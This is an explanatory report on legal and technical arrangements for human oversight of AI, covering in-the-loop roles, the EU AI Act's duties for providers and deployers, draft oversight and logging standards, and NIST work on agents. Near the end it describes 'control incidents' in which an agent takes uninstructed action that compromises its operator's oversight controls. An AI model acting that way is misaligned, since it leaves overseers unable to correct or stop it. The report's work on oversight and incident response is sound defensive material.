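# Rules, standards and review that keep AI systems under human oversight

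## What human oversight of AI means and who can require it

Human oversight of AI is the set of arrangements that let people understand, monitor, override and stop an AI system during its development and use. It ranges from a doctor who checks software's proposed diagnosis to a regulator who can order a product off the market. Lawmakers have turned to it because AI systems make mistakes their makers did not foresee and now help decide who gets a job or a loan. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk.

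*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which regulates how EU institutions handle personal data, defines oversight more narrowly in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), as monitoring by at least one human operator who evaluates the system's decisions and can intervene. Both definitions require the power to intervene, so an employee who notices a fault but has no authority to correct it is not exercising oversight under either.

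### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender to small businesses in Zhejiang, China, that has used three arrangements for assessing loan applications. From 2016 to 2020 loan officers assessed applicants themselves. From 2021 to mid-2023 an AI system evaluated every application without human intervention. Since then the system, which draws on more than 20,000 variables, has only recommended whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. A loan officer reads the recommendation, talks online with the applicant and a customer officer for about half an hour, and makes the final decision.

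The present arrangement puts a human in the loop, where a person must act before each decision takes effect. Between 2021 and 2023 the human was out of the loop. A lender could also keep a human on the loop, where the system would approve and refuse loans by itself while an officer watched the decisions and could block one before the money went out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a more distant position, over the loop, for someone who sets the system's objectives and reviews its results in aggregate.

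Not everyone uses the terms this way. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a study of consumer lending, points out that computer scientists often describe a person who helps to train a model as "in the loop". An EU expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines used the phrase for "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle", as quoted in the law firm Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Under that definition, an officer who may step in but does not have to would count as "in the loop", though most other writers would call her "on the loop".

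In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose distinguishing a person in the loop from a person on the loop by her causal role instead of by the spatial metaphor. A person in the loop is constitutive, meaning that the process cannot produce a decision without her contribution. Baum and Laux call this a gate. A person on the loop is corrective, meaning that the process produces decisions by default and she can prevent, change or override them. They place the boundary between levels 5 and 6 of a well-known scale of automation from 2000. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, while at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. At a loan desk, the same officer might read the same file on the same screen under either arrangement, but if she goes to lunch, no loans go out at level 5 and all of them go out at level 6.

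The timing of corrective work also varies. An officer can watch live, review a week's decisions afterwards, or set limits beforehand, such as a maximum sum the system may lend by itself. The individual applicant needs someone to be able to intervene before the decision takes effect. This is possible even in a slow process, such as one where decisions wait overnight for an officer to review the batch. A weekly audit that leads the lender to retrain its model may help next month's applicants, but it comes too late for anyone the system has already wrongly refused.

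The two roles fail in different ways. An officer who must decide every loan starts to approve whatever the system recommends as the queue grows, and the records still show a human decision in each case. An officer who watches the system and can intervene isn't obliged to look at any particular loan, so her attention drifts and the bad decision goes through by default. Research on human overseers documents both problems. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes remedies for each. A maximum workload per shift mostly helps the officer who must decide every case, while planted anomalies, which test whether an operator reacts, suit the one who watches.

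Baum and Laux conclude that human oversight under the AI Act is a corrective role, so a person who must click "approve" on every loan does not become an overseer by doing so. An overseer needs the preparation and the position to notice problems and intervene. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". Perfunctory human approval might satisfy its wording, but the EU's Court of Justice has read the provision more strictly in a case about credit scores. One person can be both approver and overseer, and in a small firm may have to be. The loan officer is then part of the process she is supposed to judge from outside, and Baum and Laux recommend a second, independent overseer at a higher level who looks at patterns across many decisions.

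### The three points at which a constraint can act

A rule can apply while a developer builds the system, when someone decides whether to release it, or once it is in operation.

Constraints on development determine what the system can do and what its overseers can later use to control it. They may bar certain data from a credit model, or limit the training of a model with dangerous abilities. They may also require the developer to build in a way to hand cases to a person, because instructions to staff cannot make up for a missing function. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that should recognise when income records conflict with what a claimant declared, and pass the case to a person.

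At release, an organisation can still reject a system with little harm to the public. Under the EDPS's checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly has a design fault and should not go into production until its makers have dealt with the risk. If the lender plans to have officers catch the model's many bad refusals, that is a reason to delay the model. The weakness of any release rule is that it relies on tests, which cover only the situations someone thought to include.

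Most of what people picture as oversight happens while a system is in use. Gaube and colleagues divide this oversight into layers. In the real-time layer, a loan officer corrects a single decision. In the systemic layer, a developer notices that the model's accuracy has slipped over several months and retrains it. In the compliance layer, someone checks the whole arrangement against law and contract. EDPS considers real-time oversight the most consequential because it is the last chance to act before a decision reaches the person concerned. Züger and colleagues want "human in the loop" to also cover the stages before a system is in use. Their argument has some force at a lender, where whoever sets the model's cut-off score affects far more applicants than any one loan officer does.

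### Who imposes the constraints, and with what force

Governments have the strongest powers, which extend to criminal law. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, investigators found that Boeing had knowingly misled the US aviation regulator about the aircraft's automated flight-control system, as Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) recount in *Humans in the Loop*. Prosecutors charged the company with a fraud conspiracy, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Administrative fines are more common. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 in a case where algorithms had refused credit cards to applicants of good standing with no human oversight (Clyde & Co, *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's €492,000 Fine*, 2025). According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated Credit Scoring Under Scrutiny in Europe*,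 the fine was for failures of transparency about the refusals, not for the lack of human oversight. Authorities can also ban a practice, and the same article reports that Austria's prohibited a scoring practice in a case about the credit agency KSV1870.

Regulators also issue guidance, which is less binding. Singapore's financial regulator published guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions on 7 October 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, their oversight requirements start in October 2027 and their controls over a system's life cycle start in October 2028. The EDPS's checklist is less binding still, as it is a self-assessment tool that, on its own terms, does not measure formal compliance. The force of a rule therefore depends on the type of document as well as on who wrote it.

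Standards bodies and industry associations cannot fine anyone. The Association of Banks in Singapore has a handbook on guardrails for generative AI, which the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia summarises in *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management Published for Singapore Financial Sector*, but a bank that ignores such a handbook breaks no law. Such documents gain force when a contract or statute refers to them. In the EU, a company that follows a harmonised standard (a European technical standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal) is presumed to comply with the law.

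Because developers control the system itself, they have powers that the other bodies lack. They can decline to train or release a model, attach conditions to a customer's contract, or build software that must pause and ask. They can also rewrite their own rules. A developer's reputation is the main thing holding it to a voluntary pledge, unless a regulator or customer can bring a legal claim over it. The organisation that uses a system, called the deployer in the AI Act, can add rules for its own staff. The EDPS list includes "stop-the-line" authority, which lets operators halt the entire system if they suspect a general fault, without fear of reprisal.

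Research institutions can refuse ethical approval, funding or publication. This can end a university project, but it can't constrain a lender, or a company laboratory that doesn't need their money or journals. They influence other organizations more widely through advice. For example, Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting who oversees what, which they tried out on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis.

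### What oversight is for

Crootof and colleagues complain that lawmakers who require a human in the loop rarely explain what they want the person to do. Their paper lists nine possible roles, including slowing a process down and merely preserving someone's job. Four purposes matter most for rules about AI.

The most obvious reason for human oversight is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and begin taking money from their wages and tax refunds without human involvement. Crootof and colleagues cite a later audit that found 93 percent of these accusations were wrong. Where a human reviewer took part, 44 percent were wrong. If the two groups of cases were comparable, human review greatly reduced the error rate but still let through many false accusations.

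Oversight can also protect the rights and dignity of the person a decision affects. A refused borrower may want reasons, and a chance to tell someone that the lawsuit in her file is over. Giving her both has value even if it doesn't make lending more accurate. But a decision may look legitimate because a person is involved, even when that person can't explain or change it.

A third purpose is to assign responsibility, and here the overseer's interests can differ sharply from the organisation's. Crootof and colleagues describe the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, which killed ten sailors after a confusing navigation system let crew members transfer steering control without realising it. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system. Scholars call a person in this position a "moral crumple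 zone" because they take the blame and so shield the technology and the people who chose it. *Humanwashing* (2026) adds that rules exempting systems with a human role have rewarded organisations for claiming a "human in the loop" without specifying what that human does.

The remaining purpose of oversight is to keep the power to stop a system altogether, which experts without authority cannot do. When England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that the regulator had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

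A single rule may serve one of these purposes and do nothing for another. The Zhejiang lender brought officers back largely for commercial reasons. Regulators had capped interest rates, so the model could no longer set higher rates for risky borrowers, and it was turning away too many applicants. The model had recommended refusing 61 percent of the loans that officers approved. Chen and colleagues estimate that the officers' changes lowered profit by an average of about 0.5 percent of the money lent. This lender would comply with a law that required an officer's decision on every loan. Its applicants have a person to talk to, and a regulator has someone to hold responsible, but that officer might still be unable to suspend the model if it began to refuse an entire trade by mistake.

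### Why agents made the question harder

By 2026 many AI systems were agents, which carry out a task in many steps, use tools such as email or a payment system, and may work for hours. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine one that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. Approving each action would take up the time the agent was supposed to save her, but if she only reviewed patterns later, she would find the damage after it had built up. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the overseer is now often the user, who has her own work to do and faces more steps than she can meaningfully review. Some of those steps are irreversible, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls a request for approval that arrives after one of them "notification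 rather than control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to risk and reversibility, with fewer approvals once an agent has proved reliable. Baum and colleagues put more weight on limits that a person sets before the agent starts and revises after inspecting what it did, though they still want the agent to stop and call for her when it reaches a condition she has set.

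## Legal duties to design and staff human oversight

The EU's AI Act splits responsibility for human oversight between the organisation that makes an AI system and the one that uses it. Suppose a software company sells a supermarket chain a tool that scores CVs against a job description and ranks the applicants. The chain's recruiters then interview the top-ranked applicants. The software company is the provider, which must build a tool that people can oversee. The supermarket chain is the deployer, which must choose the overseers, train them and give them authority.

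### Why the tool counts as high-risk

Both duties apply only to high-risk systems, which Article 6 of the Act defines in two ways. An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside check before sale. A stand-alone system is high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including policing, education, essential services such as credit, and employment. The employment entry covers tools meant to target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates.

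The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give an example of a tool much like the supermarket's, which produces scores and a "top 5" list. The tool is high-risk even though recruiters may override any of its recommendations. Classification depends on the provider's intended purpose for the system, which a recruiter's involvement does not change. Otherwise, a provider could escape the duty to equip a recruiter for oversight by promising that a recruiter would be involved. The draft is stricter than Bauer (2026) suggests in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*. Bauer takes it to mean that a system stays in the high-risk class if the person cannot in fact overturn its output, but the recruiters in the draft's example can do so and the tool is still high-risk.

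Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed purpose from high-risk classification if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares material for a later assessment. The work people do alongside the system can help to show that its own task is this limited. The European Commission reads the conditions narrowly. A program that converts CVs into a common format can qualify, but one that labels material "useful" or "less useful" does more than a procedural task. A program that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications is exempt, but one that chooses the qualifications itself is high-risk.

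The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning one that uses personal data to evaluate things such as their likely performance at work, as the supermarket's tool does. Splitting the tool into a parser, a scorer and a scheduler would not help the provider either. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that under the draft, linked components with a joint high-risk purpose, including those of an AI agent, count as a single system.

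Providers classify their own systems, under the supervision of national authorities. A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system*, 2026). Employers can also become providers without intending to. If the supermarket's HR department used a general-purpose AI tool to build its own CV-sifting agent, the supermarket would take on the provider's duties as well as the deployer's.

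The European Commission's guidelines on high-risk classification were still a draft in early December 2026. The Commission published the draft on 19 May, and businesses had until 23 July to suggest changes, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Even then the guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. National authorities will probably start from them anyway, so a provider that departs from them should be ready to explain why. The guidelines cover only classification, and the Commission intends to publish others on how to meet the high-risk requirements.

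### What the provider must build

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The provider can build oversight measures into the software or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Article 14(4) lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

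The person overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions. For the supermarket's recruiters, this might mean knowing that the provider tested the tool mostly on CVs in one language, or that it handles career breaks badly. A recruiter who opens one CV at a time cannot see that the tool has started to rank women lower, so the provider also needs to show her results across many applications.

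The overseer must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. This is the weakest item on the list, because a person can know about automation bias and still give in to it. Bauer cites a 2023 experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee ligament tears from MRI scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance. A warning on the screen might satisfy the wording of the Act, but a provider that wanted to change behaviour could make the recruiter record her own view of a CV before the score appears.

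Interpreting the score correctly is a separate requirement. A score of 82 might mean that an applicant resembles people the chain hired in the past, or only that her CV shares many words with the job advertisement. A recruiter who confuses the two will trust the score for the wrong reasons.

Most people associate oversight with the power to disregard, override or reverse an output, or to decide not to use the system in a particular case. This power is hard to exercise in hiring because the most consequential output of a tool that ranks applicants is the low rank it gives to hundreds of people whose CVs no one opens, and a recruiter cannot reverse a rejection she never sees. An override that worked only on the top 20 names would leave most of the tool's judgements untouched, so she also needs to be able to find an applicant ranked 212th and move him up.

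Finally, the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. For a CV tool, this would probably mean holding applications in a queue and sending no automatic rejections.

The Act also sets a minimum number of reviewers for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people from a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A security officer therefore may not stop a visitor based on a face match that only one person has checked, although a recruiter may accept the CV tool's ranking alone. Separate checks keep the second officer from copying the first, but both may still defer to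 the system. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, even though a false match in these fields can do great harm.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must then declare conformity, affix the CE mark and register the system. For hiring tools, the Act lets the provider do this check itself, so no outsider has to confirm that the override works before recruiters rely on it.

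### What the employer must do

Article 26 requires the supermarket chain to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A company can document competence and training fairly easily. Authority depends on how it treats a recruiter who disagrees with the tool. If her manager judges her by how quickly she fills vacancies, or makes her justify every override but never an acceptance, her authority is only formal. *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (McClune, 2026) describes companies that let senior staff go to pay for AI, then brought them back as contractors to supervise the software. These contractors may know the work better than anyone else in the company, but they are badly placed to halt a client's recruitment system.

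The chain must also use the tool according to the provider's instructions, monitor how it works, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk to people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them. The GDPR's limits on automated decisions also apply.

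The split between provider and deployer lets each blame the other. The software company might instruct the chain to have a trained recruiter review low scores. If the chain then gives one recruiter 3,000 applications a week, the tool is sound on paper and the recruiter is qualified, but the recruiter has too little time to oversee the tool. The Act sets no maximum workload, so a regulator would have to argue that the "necessary support" in Article 26 includes enough time.

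The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened a broader training duty, citing the burden on smaller companies as one reason. Article 4 used to require all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they need only take measures to support it. None of the eleven amendments listed in *Digital Omnibus on AI* changes Article 14 or Article 26, so the supermarket still needs competent overseers for its hiring tool, even if its general staff training achieves little.

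### When the duties start and who enforces them

None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because the same regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026. For the uses in Annex III, including hiring, they start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Parliament and Council explain that technical standards and national supervision were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

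The law firm Cobalt points out that a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its design changes substantially afterwards. A supplier that puts a CV-ranking tool on sale in November 2027 therefore has a reason not to change its design. The regulation does not define a substantial change, so it is unclear whether retraining the model on new data would count. But the European Commission notes that providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design does not change.

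The Omnibus also narrowed the class of high-risk products. AI in a product now counts as a safety component only if it serves to prevent or reduce risks to health or safety, or if its failure would create such risks. Software that only makes a machine more efficient or convenient does not count. Cobalt adds that AI in machinery, such as industrial robots, now falls largely outside the Act, and that the Commission will set safety requirements for it under separate machinery rules.

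Article 99 of the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a provider that breaches Article 14 or a deployer that breaches Article 26. A supermarket chain with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower figure, so a software supplier with a turnover of €10 million would pay at most €300,000. The Omnibus extended this relief to "small mid-caps", companies slightly too large to count as medium-sized. Banned practices carry higher fines, of up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover.

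National market surveillance authorities will enforce the rules on most hiring tools. The Commission's AI Office is solely responsible for systems built on their maker's own general-purpose model, and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The supermarket's supplier answers to a national authority if its tool runs on another company's model, but that model's developer would answer to the AI Office if it sold its own hiring tool. The office can demand information, evaluate systems and order remedies. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it can also charge up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues.

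### South Korea and Colorado

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies that offer "high-impact" AI, such as systems for hiring and loan decisions, to have people manage and supervise it. The law gives much less detail than Article 14 of the EU AI Act about what those people must be able to do. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government said it would impose no fines for at least the first year.

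Colorado relies more on the rejected person to request human review. The state never implemented the AI law it passed in 2024 and replaced it with SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026 (LawFuel, 2026, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*). The new law is narrower and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Employers will have to tell applicants before using automated technology in a hiring decision. Within 30 days, a rejected applicant must receive a plain explanation of the technology's role and how to request "meaningful human review" (葉, 2026, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*). The applicant can also ask the employer to correct false personal data.

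The Colorado law covers technology that materially influences a decision, for example by scoring or ranking people. Like the EU's rules, it can therefore apply to the supermarket's tool even though a recruiter makes the final choice. But Colorado's review starts only when a rejected applicant asks for it, which many won't do, while an overseer under the EU Act should be able to catch a bad ranking before the rejection goes out.

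Enforcement in Colorado will probably be light at first. Applicants cannot sue under the law, so only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, companies have 60 days to correct a violation unless it was deliberate or repeated. The detailed rules were still in draft when the attorney general's office held a hearing on 26 October 2026. The office had said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that this statement does not bind future enforcement. The Chamber wants companies to have at least twelve months to comply after the rules are final.

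### The missing measure of performance

Critics complain that the EU Act requires the means of oversight without setting a level of performance. McClune writes that nobody explains how to provide a competent overseer or how to enforce the requirement. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, makes the complaint more precise. Article 14 requires an ability to override, but a regulator can observe only procedure, such as whether the supermarket assigned a recruiter and sent her on a course. Her ability to spot a bad ranking doesn't show in the results, because a recruiter who never overrides the tool may have an excellent tool or may have stopped reading the CVs. That ability also declines as the tool improves.

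Bauer proposes that the provider promise to pay the customer if the oversight fails. Because customers cannot always prove a failure, the payment must be larger than the loss. If they can prove one failure in four, it must be at least four times the loss to compensate them fully on average. A court may treat such a sum as a penalty and refuse to enforce it, and Bauer knows of no court that has yet recognised maintaining human expertise as an interest that would justify it. The solution also suits hiring poorly, because an employer rarely learns that it turned away a good candidate.

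Defenders of the Act's approach can reply, with some justification, that effectiveness depends on context, so no single figure would make sense. A face match is either correct or not, so a regulator could in principle set a minimum accuracy for the people who verify matches, but nobody can say with the same certainty which rejected applicants the supermarket should have hired. Article 14 requires measures that match a system's risks, autonomy and context of use. It also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", which gives a court some basis for ruling against a useless arrangement even if the paperwork is in order.

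Accuracy also depends on context, and Article 15 of the Act sets no general figure for it, but the provider must still declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. No equivalent provision requires a provider to declare how often overseers caught errors in a trial. The software company could run such a trial by giving recruiters some CVs with deliberately wrong scores and counting how many they correct. It could then report the result with the number of CVs each recruiter handled per hour. The figure would hold only for that tool and workload, and that limit is enough to answer the argument from context. Article 9 already requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, and a regulator could read this to include the overseer's performance. Otherwise, the requirement would have to come from the harmonised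 standards, most of which were still under development in October 2026.

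## Technical standards that turn the duty into tests

A law that requires people to oversee a system "effectively" gives a software company little detail about what to build. Since 1985, EU legislators have set the essential requirements for products and largely left the details to technical standards written by standards bodies. For high-risk AI, those standards will largely determine how much a provider must prove about human oversight.

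### From the Commission's request to the CE mark

A harmonised standard starts with a formal request from the European Commission. In May 2023, before the AI Act had passed, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, for standards in ten areas, including risk management, logging and human oversight. It amended the request in 2025 to match the final law.

JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Experts join it through their national standards bodies. In reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the European Commission said that seven of its officials are registered with the committee as observers, who explain the law and point out problems but do not draft or vote. When a draft is ready, the national bodies open it to public enquiry, in which anyone can comment. The members of CEN and CENELEC then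 hold a formal vote.

The Commission checks the finished standard against criteria it has agreed with the two organisations. The text must leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests must be reproducible, and its requirements must concern the product, not a company's competence or resources. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The European Parliament or a member state can object afterwards, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

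Citation creates the presumption of conformity, which the European Commission describes as moving the burden of proof to public authorities. The supplier of the supermarket's CV tool could then use the standard in its own conformity assessment. An annex matches each clause to an article of the Act, so the supplier can work through the clauses, file the evidence and affix the CE mark. The supplier may meet Article 14 another way, but it would then have to justify its method without the presumption. The presumption extends only to the requirements a standard covers, and these apply to the provider, so a supermarket that gives one recruiter 3,000 applications a week is not protected by its supplier's compliance.

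### The draft standard on human oversight

JTC 21 first put logging, transparency and human oversight into a single draft, on which comments closed in November 2024, and later split it up. The part on oversight, prEN 18229-3, became a separate project in March 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's page *AI trustworthiness framework* (ISS, 2026). The public enquiry in Germany ran from 7 August to 7 October 2026.

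According to its table of contents, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a 29-page document from the German standards institute DIN, starts by having the provider identify risk scenarios and a "reaction timeframe". For example, the CV tool might mark down applicants with career breaks. The time to react would be the interval between the ranking and the rejection email. If the emails go out at once, no recruiter can intervene, and the supplier would have to build in a delay or find another safeguard. Separate clauses cover systems in which real-time intervention is technically infeasible, and overseers who face overload or conflict.

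The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. For example, a recruiter could review a sample of rejected CVs every Friday, or receive an alert when the share of women in the top 50 drops sharply. The provider must select and document its measures, and can leave some to the deployer under conditions set in the draft. The draft also has a clause on "limitations on residual risk", which could stop the supplier from leaving the whole risk to the supermarket's recruiters.

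The draft then sets functional requirements for four kinds of intervention: disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it, and moving the system to a safe state. Disregarding a score takes no special software, but reversing one might mean reopening an application after the rejection has gone out. Other clauses cover training material, instructions for use, technical documentation and help with interpreting outputs.

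The clauses on remote biometric identification are the most detailed. They include "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs", which suggests that the software must hold back a match until the reviewers have finished, and mechanisms to keep the reviewers independent of each other. An inspector can therefore test the Act's two-person rule by trying to release a match that only one person has confirmed.

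The draft also has a clause on testing for automation bias, which partly supplies the measure of performance that Article 14 lacks. The clause shares a single page with one on awareness of automation bias and the start of another on interpreting outputs. That leaves room to require providers to test, but hardly enough to specify how many recruiters should take part, how many wrong scores they should see, and what proportion they must catch. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the JRC, the Commission's in-house research centre, had expected "verifiable outcomes" and clear criteria for testing whether oversight measures work, with human participants where necessary. It also accepted that no standard could prescribe measures for every system.

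### Records for the overseer and the investigator

An overseer who suspects that the tool has begun to mark people down for career breaks needs records of what it did, as does a regulator investigating a complaint. The logging standard, prEN 18229-1, specifies those records. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* requires a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs should help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor operation.

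An event is a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not occur, so an alert that should have reached the recruiter but never did would count. For the purposes of the Act, the draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must be good enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system was the version placed on the market and was working within its intended purpose.

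How much a provider must log depends on the harm that could result. If the harm is irreversible, the provider must ensure that logs last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. That could take far longer than the six months for which the Act requires deployers to keep logs. For example, a rejected job applicant might learn only two years later that the hiring tool had penalised people like her. But the provider itself assesses the harm, and could argue that a lost job opportunity is reversible because she can apply again.

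For biometric systems, the draft has separate clauses on logging the period of use, the reference database, the input data and the people who took part in the review. For high-risk systems in general, the JRC suggested a minimum that included timestamps, software versions, and users' actions and decisions. The last item makes a log useful for judging oversight. A record of the tool's scores shows what the recruiter saw. If it also shows that she accepted 300 of them in ten minutes, an investigator has evidence that she was not reading the CVs.

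### A certificate for the organisation

A supplier that wants something to show customers before the European standards are ready can seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard. It sets out an AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. The supermarket can take a certificate as evidence that its supplier works methodically, but not that a recruiter can find and correct a bad ranking.

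The standard also does not create a presumption of conformity. The Commission considered using it for the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires, but ruled it unsuitable because its concept of risk and overall objective differ from the Act's. The JRC explains that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, while the Act protects the people whom the AI affects. A hiring tool that saves money but unfairly rejects older applicants might look acceptable under such international standards. JTC 21 has therefore written a separate quality management standard for the Act, CEN's *prEN 18286* (2025).

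An international document on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, is also in development. Comments on it closed in Germany in February 2026, according to DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). The title describes the document as guidance, and the JRC notes that a document containing only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity.

### American work on AI agents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has concentrated on AI agents. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative, launched in early 2026, aims to support industry-led standards for security, identity, interoperability and testing. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) points out that NIST's frameworks are not binding but often influence procurement and what regulators expect of the companies they supervise. NIST also asked for comments on how to secure agents, including how people should supervise them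 and when an agent should refer a matter to a person.

A NIST concept paper from the same period covers identity and authorisation, meaning who an agent is and what it may do. If a recruiter's agent rejects 40 applicants overnight through her account, the log will attribute the rejections to her. If the agent has its own identity, the log can record that the agent rejected them and who gave it permission. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that the project would examine such records, tracing each action to the agent and then to the human authority behind it. NIST wants to adapt protocols such as OAuth and OpenID Connect, which websites already use to sign people in and to give applications limited access to their accounts.

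NIST has since published two blog posts on the subject. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argues for a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) explains how to design one.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, issued by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, sets out ten practices for handling incidents while developers train and evaluate agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant action that nobody instructed and that compromises its operator's controls, including those meant to ensure human oversight. Developers should check that their monitors work, preserve evidence, shut down the activity, and verify containment before they let the agent resume. They should also notify the government. The practices go further than the logging draft in saying what to do once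 oversight has failed, but they are voluntary.

### Late standards and closed meetings

The European standards are late. CEN scheduled the logging draft to reach public enquiry by February 2025, but it did not do so until 28 May 2026. CEN now plans to publish the standard on 30 May 2027, which leaves the Commission about six months to review it before the duties for hiring tools begin. The oversight draft reached enquiry more than two months after the logging draft, so the Commission will probably have less time to review it.

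In 2024 the JRC attributed the delays to the difficulty of agreeing on what new standards should cover. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their level of detail, structure and how they fitted together. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged that building fundamental rights into product safety law might be a new challenge for the drafters. It has said it could issue guidance to fill the gaps, and that it will reconsider writing its own "common specifications" if the standards prove inadequate. Spain's AI regulator, AESIA (2025), published interim guidance on human oversight that refers readers to the old combined draft, which JTC 21 has since split up.

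Critics also object to who writes the standards. In *Inclusive AI governance*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Galvagna (2023) argued that standards organisations seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. A seemingly technical limit on how much risk a supplier may leave to a recruiter also determines how much protection job applicants get. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55 percent, while 9 percent represented civil society (Euronews, 2025).

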